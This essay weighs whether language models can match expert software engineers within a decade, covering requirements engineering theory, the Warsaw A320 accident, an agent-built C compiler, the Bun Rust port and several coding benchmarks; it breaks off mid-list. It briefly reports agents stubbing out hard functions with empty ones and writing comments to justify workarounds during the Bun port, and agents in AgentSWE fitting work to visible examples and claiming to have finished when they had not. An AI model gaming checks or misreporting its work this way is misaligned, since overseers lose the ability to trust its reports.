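# Expert-level open-ended software work and whether language models can reach it within a decade

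## What expert software work involves and what the sceptics claim

Software engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining programs that other people depend on. It includes writing code, but also finding out what the program is for, learning how the warehouse, clinic or bank around it runs, deciding how the program should behave, checking that it does, and keeping it useful when circumstances change. Since about 2022, large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, have taken over a growing share of the code-writing. Today they usually work as coding agents, which use tools to read, write and run code in a loop with little step-by-step direction.

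The argument is now mostly about the parts of the job other than coding. Open-ended software work starts from a need or a problem rather than a finished description of the program. For example, a clinic manager may complain that patients keep missing appointments, and someone has to turn that complaint into a specification of the screens, data fields and reminder rules of an appointment system. An expert here means an experienced professional a client can rely on to do the whole job. Some sceptics hold that language models will not match experts at the whole job within ten years, however well they code.

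Sceptics most often base their doubts on requirements elicitation, which means finding out from people and their work what the software must achieve, including what they do not think to say. In Stack Overflow's *The hardest part of building software is not coding, it's requirements* (2023), a programmer with fifteen years' experience recalls a project for online shops that sold customised products. The legal terms shown to a buyer had to fit the product and the buyer's US state. The programmer noticed that a user could override the correct terms later in the process, which contradicted a requirement the client had signed, and asked whether to remove the option. The client, a senior executive who knew the business well, answered, "That will never happen". A few weeks before launch, one of the client's testers reported that it was happening.

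Another ground is domain knowledge, which consists of facts about the field and surroundings in which the software will work that are true whether or not the software exists. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, concludes that checking whether requirements are consistent, complete and feasible requires a thorough grasp of the field's constraints and risks. Even a field's everyday words can be ambiguous. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the software theorist Michael Jackson gives the example of "flight". Airline staff use the word all day, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same busy shuttle flight at once. People who deal with such cases every week know what to do about them, often through tacit knowledge, meaning rules they have not written down or cannot state.

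The remaining ground is understanding how people will use the software in the physical world. The same Stack Overflow contributor joined a team that wanted to survey people about Covid symptoms by text message, in a region without reliable wifi. The programmer asked how respondents would enter answers to multiple-choice questions, and what should happen when an answer matched none of the options. After enough of these questions, the team dropped the project. Although the programmer contributed no code, they reasonably count this as a success.

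### Three versions of the claim

Sceptics do not all assert the same thing, and the versions need different evidence.

The in-principle version of the sceptics' claim is that language models cannot do this work at all, because the information it needs is in people's heads or out in the world and never in the text a model receives. The Stack Overflow essay leans this way when it ends by saying that AI "can't read your mind", but human programmers can't either. The programmer in the story about the legal terms had the same access to the client as any other interviewer. The programmer did well to notice a contradiction and ask about it, but got a wrong answer and let the matter drop. We can test whether a model notices contradictions and asks about them, and a few well-documented successes from a bare statement of need would refute the in-principle version.

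The ten-year version of the sceptics' claim is that models might get there eventually, but not soon. Jason Gorman, who founded the training company Codemanship, comes closest to this view, though he does not give a number of years. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced in December, Gorman wrote that the hard part of programming is knowing exactly what to ask for, and that it will probably stay the hard part "for many years to come". Gorman uses AI assistants himself. In SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), he discusses how to get the best out of them and argues that older disciplines such as writing tests first matter more with them. Of the sceptics' claims, this is the one that forecasters with dated predictions can contradict directly, and a trend in measured performance is better evidence about it than any single success or failure.

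The replacement version of the sceptics' claim is that even if models become able to do the work, they will not displace the experts. In *The Post-Developer Era*, Comeau (2025) revisits his March 2023 prediction that language models would augment developers rather than replace them. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* supports a similar view with the history of programmers moving from wiring circuits to machine instructions, then to assembly language, then to Fortran and COBOL. Each step ended programming as people then knew it, but programming continued. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that spreads slowly, take a related position. Tests of ability cannot settle this version of the claim, because it depends on who is responsible when something breaks, how much more software people want once it is cheap, and what clients will trust.

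Some sceptics are difficult to place, including Dave Thomas, a signatory of the 2001 Manifesto for Agile Software Development. In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, written in early 2025, he argued that people don't know what they want, so code generated from their descriptions reproduces their mistakes. Thomas uses AI himself but objects to companies that remove the humans from the process. He compares this with the "waterfall" projects of the 1970s to 1990s, where teams wrote the full description before they started building. He says people rescued those projects by ignoring patently wrong instructions, talking to each other, and later learning to work in small steps with constant feedback. His argument is strong against building blindly from a first description, but much weaker against an agent that also works in small steps and shows its user each result, unless the agent fails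 to learn from the feedback.

### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

In 1997 Jackson and Pamela Zave published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which gave the field a precise account of what separates wanting something from describing a program. Zave sums up its message by writing that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The environment is the part of the world that the software is meant to affect. The machine is the computer running the software. The definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* condenses for students, come to this:

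- A requirement (R) is a statement of what should be true in the world once the software is in use.
- Domain knowledge (K) is what holds in the world regardless of the software.
- A specification (S) is a description of how the software must behave, precise enough to build from.

The three have to fit together in one way:

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". If the software behaves as S describes and the world is as K describes, then R follows by deduction, without any further fact about the world. Jackson, who writes E for K in his paper, insists on that last condition. Any unstated fact the deduction relied on would be another claim about the world that somebody would have to check.

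His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody has pressed the button. The software can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction, and read a sensor at each floor. So the developer needs K: the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor runs upwards, the sensor at a floor switches on when the car is 8.25 inches below it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. S follows easily from these facts: run the motor upwards, wait for the sensor, and switch the motor off. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. A programmer could implement S without knowing that lifts exist. But if the brake wears and the car begins to travel 14 inches after the motor stops, the same program will still satisfy S and the car will stop 5.75 inches above the floor.

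Jackson also describes a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to write down, but no software can meet it with ordinary lift equipment, because that equipment can't detect which passenger pressed which button. An expert would notice this and tell the customer that it requires new equipment.

In terms of this relation, coding is going from S to a working program, and elicitation is the search for R. The sceptics' other two grounds both concern K, one about the field and the other about the people who will use the system. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls assumptions about people "expectations", because the software cannot enforce them. His example is a car that releases its own handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the speed rises only when the driver presses the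 accelerator to move off. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, which probably nobody interviewed about handbrakes would mention. On a hot day, then, the handbrake may release while the driver is sitting still.

New software also changes the world around it, so K has to describe the world after the software is installed. Jackson remarks that this is notoriously hard to predict when it involves human habits and skills.

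### Lufthansa Flight 2904

The most familiar illustration of a false K is an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Van Lamsweerde credits the example to a book that Jackson published in 1995. In its simple form it runs as follows:

- R: the braking aids are available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: the software enables the braking aids exactly when the sensors report that the aircraft is moving on the runway.
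- K: the sensors report this exactly when it is so.

R follows from K and S together. The word "exactly" matters because braking aids that came on in the air could cause a crash, so designers lock them until the sensors show a landing. But on a wet runway, tyres can ride on a film of water (aquaplaning), and the wheels may not spin as they would on dry ground. K is then false, and R fails even though the software does what S requires.

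The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), is more complicated. A weather front was bringing heavy rain across the airport. Pilots of two earlier aircraft had warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the Airbus crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. Meanwhile, the wind had shifted behind them, and the tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The right main landing gear touched the ground 770 metres along the runway. The flight recorder registered the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of runway left. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The training captain and one passenger died, and 68 people survived.

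There was no single lock on the braking aids. Each device had its own condition:

| Device | Condition for use | Time after the right gear touched down |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wing and cut its lift) | Compressed shock absorbers on both main gears, with a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress each, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both | 11 seconds to full extension |
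| Thrust reversers | Compressed shock absorbers on both main gears | 12 seconds to first movement, 14 to full effect |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both gears above 80% of a computed reference speed | About 13 seconds |

The commission's document is inconsistent about the condition in the last row. Its description of the braking system gives the condition shown in the table and adds that the 72-knot figure plays no part in it. But according to its narrative of the accident, the wheels had to reach 72 knots before the brakes would operate.

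The textbook version also overstates the water's part in the delay. The pilot had banked the aircraft slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, and it came down fast and so lightly that the wings still carried much of its weight. The left shock absorber did not compress. The first assumption to fail was therefore something like "an aircraft rolling along a runway has its weight on both main legs". The commission thought aquaplaning probably began early in the landing run, helped by the high speed and worn tyres. Its clearest recorded effect came near the end, when deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 metres. Even R is open to dispute, and Jackson would want to settle whether an aircraft with one leg firmly down and the other barely touching is "moving on the runway" before anyone started writing S.

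The commission named the crew's decisions, not the software, as the cause. These included the decision to continue landing when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It treated the braking design and the manual's thin information about landing distances as factors that had affected the crew's actions. It also found that the pilots could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, and it recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. The division of blame remains open to argument. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, from the RVS research group at the University of Bielefeld, reports that the group's own causal analysis found fundamental factors that the commission mentions in the body of its text but leaves out of its list of causes.

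With these corrections, the example still supports Jackson's point, because a correct program met its specification and the requirement failed. To foresee the problem, an engineer had to know how pilots land in a crosswind and what worn tyres do in standing water, which is the sort of knowledge the sceptics doubt that models have. But the example helps the sceptics less than it seems to, because expert level means the level real professionals reach, including their oversights. The engineers who designed the A320 were experts by any standard, and they either missed the assumption or judged it an acceptable risk.

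### Brooks's arithmetic

Another argument for scepticism is that faster coding may bring only limited gains. In "No Silver Bullet" (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, predicted that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He based this on a distinction between essential and accidental difficulty. Essential difficulty lies in deciding what the software must do and working out the interlocking concepts that will do it. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools of the day, such as having to reserve and release computer memory by hand, which many programming languages now do automatically.

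Let a be the share of all effort that goes into accidental difficulty. A tool that removes all of it leaves 1 − a of the effort, so the same people produce 1/(1 − a) times as much. If half the effort is accidental, output doubles. A tenfold gain needs 1/(1 − a) = 10, or a = 0.9, so removing all accidental difficulty achieves it only if that difficulty takes up at least nine-tenths of engineers' effort.

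*Let's talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 essay by a programmer of database-backed websites, applies this to language models and accepts that they therefore cannot deliver a tenfold gain. The programmer suspects that in many mature fields the accidental share of the work is now so small that even a twofold gain would be a surprise. The essay describes most of the job as talking to people who want software, finding out what they need, splitting the work into pieces, testing prototypes and reviewing. It also borrows an example from the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, in which a model takes 3 minutes to write code that took a person 30, but a colleague still needs five hours to review it. The total time falls from 330 minutes to 303, a gain of about 9%, which disappears if the person using the model spends the 27 saved minutes checking its code.

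A critic can dispute the size of a, but the more interesting premise to dispute is that a tool can remove only accidental difficulty. That premise was reasonable in 1986. The most ambitious tools Brooks considered were for "automatic programming", which he defined as generating a program from a statement of the problem's specifications. In Zave and Jackson's terms, such a tool starts from S, after people have done the hard part. A model that interviews users, proposes R, questions K and drafts S is working on the essential part. If it takes over a further share b of the total effort this way, the gain becomes 1/(1 − a − b), which is ten when a is 0.5 and b is 0.4. Brooks showed that the essential part is large and hard, but not that only a person can do it. The 2026 essay, which argues mainly against claims about the speed of generating code, does not show this either. To rule out a large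 b, sceptics have to go back to their three grounds.

### Time spent coding, and Naur's theory in the head

In an earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks advised managers to plan for coding to take one-sixth of the time. Studies of developers' working time have since found that coding takes anywhere from 9% to 61% of it. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of 1.2 on Brooks's rule, 1.1 at the bottom of the studies' range and about 2.6 at the top. The range probably reflects different definitions of coding, which may or may not include debugging, as much as real differences between jobs, so any single figure from it is suspect.

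The share of time spent coding is also a poor estimate of *a*. People settle essential questions while they type, and the Stack Overflow essayist admits to discovering some of a project's difficulties only after starting to code. Much of the remaining time goes to work that an agent might also do, such as testing and reviewing. The figures therefore limit the gains from faster typing, but not the gains from a system that does more than type.

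The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that programmers' main product is a theory in their own heads. This theory is an understanding of how the program relates to the real-world activity it supports, why each part is as it is, and how to adapt it sensibly to new requests. The code and documents are by-products that never contain the whole theory. Naur gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which one group wrote and a second group set out to extend. The second group had the annotated code, a full written account of the design and the first group's advice. It still repeatedly proposed changes that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length and would have ruined the compiler's structure. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody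 can rebuild the theory from documents alone.

If Naur was right, an agent that knows a program only from its files is in a worse position than the second group, because it has no authors to consult. That would support the in-principle version of the sceptics' claim, or at least suggest a long delay. But his evidence was a case or two involving people, and the people in the compiler story did better when the original authors corrected them. An agent can also run a program thousands of times, read every recorded change to it and question its users. Naur's standard is still useful for judging whether an agent understands a program well enough to explain why a part is as it is and to meet a new demand without wrecking the design.

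## A C compiler and the port of Bun: agents working from a complete specification

In some software jobs, S, the description of how the program must behave, is settled before work begins. An existing program or a large collection of tests defines correct behavior, and the developer has to write code that matches it. Two projects from 2026 show how far coding agents get with such jobs. Agents wrote a C compiler in one project and translated Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, from one programming language to another in the other.

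### The compiler

Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in the language Rust. According to his *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he asked for a compiler that used no outside code, could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), could produce code for several kinds of processor, and was compatible with GCC, a free compiler that volunteers and companies have improved since the 1980s. He specified a few points of the internal design and left the rest to the agents.

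Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and an endless loop started a new session whenever one finished. To claim a task, an agent named it in a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the version-control system, forced the second to choose another. The agent then wrote its code, merged the others' changes, submitted its own and deleted its text file. No agent directed the others, and most worked on whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. Carlini gave a few agents ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicated code, writing documentation and criticising the design as a Rust programmer would.

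Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the tests had to be nearly perfect because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests as he noticed new kinds of mistake. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. This stopped working with the Linux kernel because compiling it is a single enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

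Carlini solved the problem by using GCC. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again. If one file among a thousand is at fault and each attempt halves the suspects, ten attempts will find it. Agents with different random selections could therefore work on different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and these took extra work to find. The method depends on GCC already compiling every file correctly.

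Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families and compile other large programs, such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler suites. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, and the best of them, Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

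The compiler can't replace GCC, and it fails to compile some projects. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a file that runs, were still so buggy that Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. On x86 machines, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code that runs in that mode must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC for that stage. Carlini calls the compiler's own Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert might write.

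He tried hard to remove several of these limits but didn't fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. This resembles Naur's story of the group that inherited a compiler and damaged its structure. The model started each session with no memory of earlier ones and had to recover its understanding from the code and the notes they had left, which Naur thought nobody could do. This is some evidence for Naur's view, though one project with one model can't confirm it.

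The agents had no internet access while they worked, but the source code of GCC and several other C compilers is public, and Opus 4.6 had probably seen some of it in training. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the result. According to Willison (2026), he was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship become more important as writing code becomes automatic.

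### The Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. Users download it over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which the programmer has to release memory by hand. JavaScript reclaims memory automatically, and combining the two approaches regularly caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes behind them, but switching to Rust meant translating 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that this would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could have fixed no bugs. He says he would never have done it without agents.

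Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he is reporting on his employer's product.

Sumner made the decisions that shaped the port. He chose Rust over switching to C++ or keeping Zig with stricter coding rules. He had everything translated at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. He wanted the new code to follow the old almost line by line so that his team could still maintain it, and he postponed making it look like normal Rust. He spent about three hours with Claude deciding which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns, and Claude wrote these up as a porting guide. Agents then compiled a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

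The port took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 agents working at once. Sumner organised them into about 50 workflows, or scripted loops. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning. They caught, for example, a bug where Bun handed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, and then released the block itself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first translation of all the files at about two days. None of the translated code worked at that stage. Untangling the dependencies between its parts exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a queue of tasks.

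Sumner watched the output and corrected the loops, but left the code to the agents. When agents erased one another's work with careless git commands, he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for every part to compile, agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the workarounds stopped within hours.

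Bun's own test suite checked that the Rust version behaved like the Zig original. The suite was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it ran unchanged against the Rust version. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million individual checks. Two days after the first complete run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. Before merging it, he checked that the tests were really running, tried commands by hand, and read much of the Rust alongside the Zig. At Anthropic's published prices, the work cost about $165,000.

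By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. He describes four:

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Zig always runs the code inside an assertion (a built-in check), but the Rust form the agents used leaves it out of released versions | Live reloading broke in some projects that use React |
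| Bun's Zig code ignored a stray last byte in some text, and the Rust replacement treated it as a fatal error | Reading such text crashed Bun |
| An agent left a placeholder where the size of a table belonged | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded |
| The Zig version handled colour markers before inserting a package's name, and the Rust version afterwards | The package "oxfmt" appeared on screen as "oxfmtr" |

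Against these, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Most of his speed measurements improved by 2% to 5%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison reported in July that Claude Code on users' machines included the new Bun, although Bun itself had released that version only through its early-access channel. The database company Prisma also adopted it after finding that it fixed a memory leak and a connection failure. This is a good record, but the port had been in Bun's main code for only eight weeks when Sumner published his count, and memory errors can take much longer to appear.

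### Tests and reference programs as substitutes for a specification

Nobody wrote out a full S for either project, because each had a substitute for it. A perfect port behaves exactly as the old program does on every input, so an agent can find the correct behaviour for an input by running the old program. A test suite is a weaker substitute because it covers a finite list of inputs, and a new program can pass every test and still differ from the old one on other inputs. Bun's 19 faults evidently involved behaviour the tests didn't cover. Once someone noticed a fault, they could still run the old version to see what should have happened.

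This arrangement suits agents because they can check their work in seconds or minutes, thousands of times, without a person present, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But P only tests for agreement with S. When agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust, they copied at least one old mistake, a miscounted position at the end of a table. Even a perfect port will serve users badly if the original program did.

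Researchers have also turned this arrangement into benchmarks. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 programs to rebuild, from small command-line tools to FFmpeg. The agents could run each program and read its documentation, but they couldn't see its source code or the tests used to evaluate their version. When the benchmark launched in May, none of nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The models also tended to put all their code in one file, where human programmers would have divided it up.

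Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what the software should do. The program is a better source, because it responds at once, gives the same output for the same inputs, and shows exactly how it behaves. A person can be confident and mistaken, as the client in the story about legal terms was.

The research organisation Epoch AI built the benchmark *MirrorCode* with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *MirrorCode*'s tasks are similar, but agents see some of the tests and have far more time and money. Epoch AI writes that the original program, its documentation and the examples "act as a precise specification". Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests,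 so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule.

Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode overall, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but every model failed on the most complex programs. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Opus 4.7 had fully solved none of the tasks in ProgramBench, where its attempts cost $3.81 on average. The choice of programs may explain some of the difference, but MirrorCode's visible tests and larger budget probably matter more. Models have also probably seen the source code of many of these programs in training. Epoch AI found that they rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised, but it can't rule out that memorisation helps.

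### Written requirements with no program to copy

Without P, an agent has to rely on a document. Zeng, Li and colleagues tested this with E2EDevBench in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (November 2025). They took 50 recent Python projects, averaging about 2,000 lines, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a list of requirements from each project's code. People then corrected the lists. Agents running Gemini 2.5 models received only the list for each project. Most items describe features of the program, so in Jackson's terms they are closer to S than to R.

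To judge the results, a separate agent adapted the original project's tests to the new code. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked three times whether each requirement was implemented, and a requirement counted as met only if all three verdicts were positive. On a sample of 546 requirements, the model's verdicts matched those of three human judges 76% to 84% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other.

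The best arrangement, in which one agent wrote the program and another tested and repaired it, met 53.5% of the requirements. The averages imply about 58 requirements per project, of which this arrangement met 31 and missed 16, while the judge's three verdicts conflicted on the remaining 11. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from just over half to nearly three-quarters, and unanimous mistakes by the judge could put it outside that range.

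Zeng and colleagues traced 1,000 unmet requirements to their causes:

- The agent overlooked the requirement altogether: 27.9%
- It misread or oversimplified the requirement: 22.2%
- An earlier feature that this one depended on was faulty: 21.0%
- It handled only the simplest case: 12.5%
- The problem was technically too hard for it: 3.2%

Other causes, such as poor design and weak checking, make up the rest. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness was comprehension and planning. When they sorted the same failures by what was wrong with the code, the largest group, at 34.1%, was features that the agent had built but that behaved incorrectly. The two counts can both be right, because an agent that misreads a sentence in the specification produces wrong code. But the second count gives less support to the idea that the agents are good programmers who merely missed part of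 the specification.

Adding a third agent to write a design first, which meant the agents had to write part of S themselves, made the results worse. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requirements met fell from 53.5% to 32.8%, apparently because the programming agent followed the design even where it departed from the requirements.

Those models date from 2025, and later ones do much better when the document is good enough. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) reused 165 ProgramBench programs. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a detailed specification of each program from its tests, then revise it until few of the remaining errors were due to the specification. The median specification was over 5,000 words long. Given only these specifications, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that passed 92.7% of the original tests on average, and Claude Opus 5 reached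 91.8%. ProgramBench requires a program to pass every test, which is harder than reaching a high average, so these results don't show that the models can now rebuild the programs completely.

The same models were much worse at writing the tests. Egashira and colleagues made an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each violating one requirement, and counted how many the agents' tests detected. Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% and Astra's caught 50.1%. One faulty version had a search command that ignored the second of several files, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed the fault because it tested the command with only one file. Letting Sol run the correct program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear wording in the requirements was not the main obstacle. The study gives no score for human testers, and it selected faults that the original tests were certain to catch, so 55% might be a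 good score for any other set of tests, though it is still too low to justify leaving an agent unsupervised on a new program.

Two other benchmarks qualify the good scores. *SWE-AGI* (2026) asked agents to build parsers, interpreters and similar programs from published technical standards in MoonBit, a new language with little existing code to copy. Their performance fell sharply on the harder systems with long specifications. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents from a description of what the user needed, and none came close to delivering it. Some fitted their work to the visible examples, and some claimed to have finished when they had not. Much of the gap between this result and the 92% may be because a good AI agent is harder to specify exactly than a file-search command.

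### How much of the expert's job this is

A sceptic can fairly call the compiler and the port the easy part, because both had a complete specification and few projects start with one. *SpecBench* (2026) similarly criticises coding benchmarks in general for assuming a "perfect specification" and skipping the work of designing one. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their specifications with the developers' own documentation for 30 programs, the share of faults that Sol's tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Users who reveal their needs only gradually, or leave some out, make the job harder still.

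The Bun port is also consistent with Brooks's arithmetic. It was meant to remove an accidental difficulty, releasing memory by hand. Sumner estimated that the port would have taken three engineers a year, or about 690 working days, but he spent only 11 on it. If his estimate is sound and we ignore the repairs afterwards, that is a gain of roughly sixty times. By Brooks's formula, a gain that large is possible when nearly all of a task's effort is accidental. Sumner and his colleagues had already done the essential work over five years, by deciding what Bun should do.

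But professionals did count this as expert work until recently. Sumner concedes that rewrites have historically been a terrible idea, and a company that wanted a C compiler would not have given the job to a beginner. Brooks's essential difficulty also includes working out a program's interlocking concepts, and Carlini left most of that to the agents that wrote the compiler. Their design worked well enough to compile Linux, but they often broke the program when they tried to extend it. These results don't show whether the maintainers of an established project would accept code of that quality.

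The easy-part reading is therefore right about elicitation, which neither project tested, but the rest of the work matters more than that reading implies. Much commercial programming replaces an old system with a new one that has to do the same things, and the old system can then serve as P. For such work, the ten-year version of the sceptics' claim already looks doubtful, because scores on MirrorCode rose from about 30% to 56% in a year. New software has no P, so someone has to decide what correct behaviour is and write tests for it. Carlini spent most of his own time on this in the compiler project.

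## SWE-INTERACT: the same tasks when a user reveals the requirements gradually

The C compiler and the Bun port both started from a complete specification, but clients often mention a detail only after seeing it done wrong. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this makes the work. In June 2026 the researchers, who work at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, gave five models 75 programming tasks in two forms. In one form, the model received complete instructions. In the other, a user simulated by a language model began with a vague request and supplied the rest bit by bit. The best models solved about half the tasks with complete instructions and about a quarter with the simulated user.

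### The experiment

Raghavendra and colleagues picked 25 tasks with long, layered instructions from each of three benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the part of SWE Atlas that deals with reorganising existing code. Each task came with a codebase to change, a set of checks, and full instructions that named the functions the checks would call.

In the interactive form, the model playing the user received the full instructions but not the checks. It also received a description of how to behave, which Raghavendra and colleagues based on SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. SWE-chat labels each session by way of working and type of user, and the description combined the most common of each. The most common way of working is "vibecoding", in which the agent writes more than 99% of the code. The most common type of user is the "Expert Nitpicker", typically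 a senior developer who sends short, casual messages, cares about exact details and keeps asking for corrections. Basing the description on real sessions does not show how closely the simulated user resembles a real person.

A session goes like this:

1. The user sends a short request, such as adding a layer to a networking library so that one connection can carry several independent streams of data.
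2. The agent explores the code and writes a plan. The user approves any reasonable plan and tells the agent to use its own judgment on most details.
3. The agent writes a first version.
4. The user looks through the agent's files, though it can't run the program, and asks for one correction.
5. The agent revises its work, and the two repeat the previous step until the user has nothing left to ask for.
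6. The original benchmark's checks run on the final code. The user's approval has no effect on the score.

In the networking task, the user first wanted the function that starts a session to also return an error. In later messages, the user asked for particular configuration fields, then exactly six named counters, then a different way to open a stream, and then a missing function that returns a stream's number. An agent could hardly have guessed most of these details, and neither could a human programmer.

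Each model attempted the interactive tasks twice, once with Claude Opus 4.7 as the user and once with GPT 5.5, for 150 runs. Each model attempted the tasks with complete instructions only once because of the cost.

| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved with gradual instructions | 95% confidence interval for gradual instructions | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 20.2–34.3% | 3.2 times |
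| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 18.5–32.1% | 3.9 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 12.1–24.2% | 3.0 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 9.9–21.2% | 1.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 13.2–25.7% | 3.3 times |

The average cost of a run rose from $5.09 to $11.80 for Opus 4.8 and from $2.78 to $9.84 for GPT 5.5.

The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat two attempts at the same task as unrelated. With complete instructions, the same formula gives about 40% to 62% for Opus 4.8 and 37% to 59% for GPT 5.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall in their scores. The intervals overlap for the other three models. Sonnet 4.6 solved 16 of 75 tasks with complete instructions and succeeded in 28 of 150 attempts when the user revealed the requirements gradually, a difference of two tasks in 75. Its score may have fallen less because the few tasks it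 could solve were the ones with the fewest details to get wrong.

SWE-INTERACT reports no scores for human developers working with the same user, so we don't know how much an expert's score would have fallen. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 are also older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did well on the detailed written specifications in TestSuiteBench.

### Why the runs failed

GPT 5.5 read 287 of the failed runs and gave each one any of five labels that applied. Its labels divide up as follows:

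- Technical bugs, about a third: the agent understood the requirement but wrote faulty code. In the networking task, one of the six counters stayed at zero.
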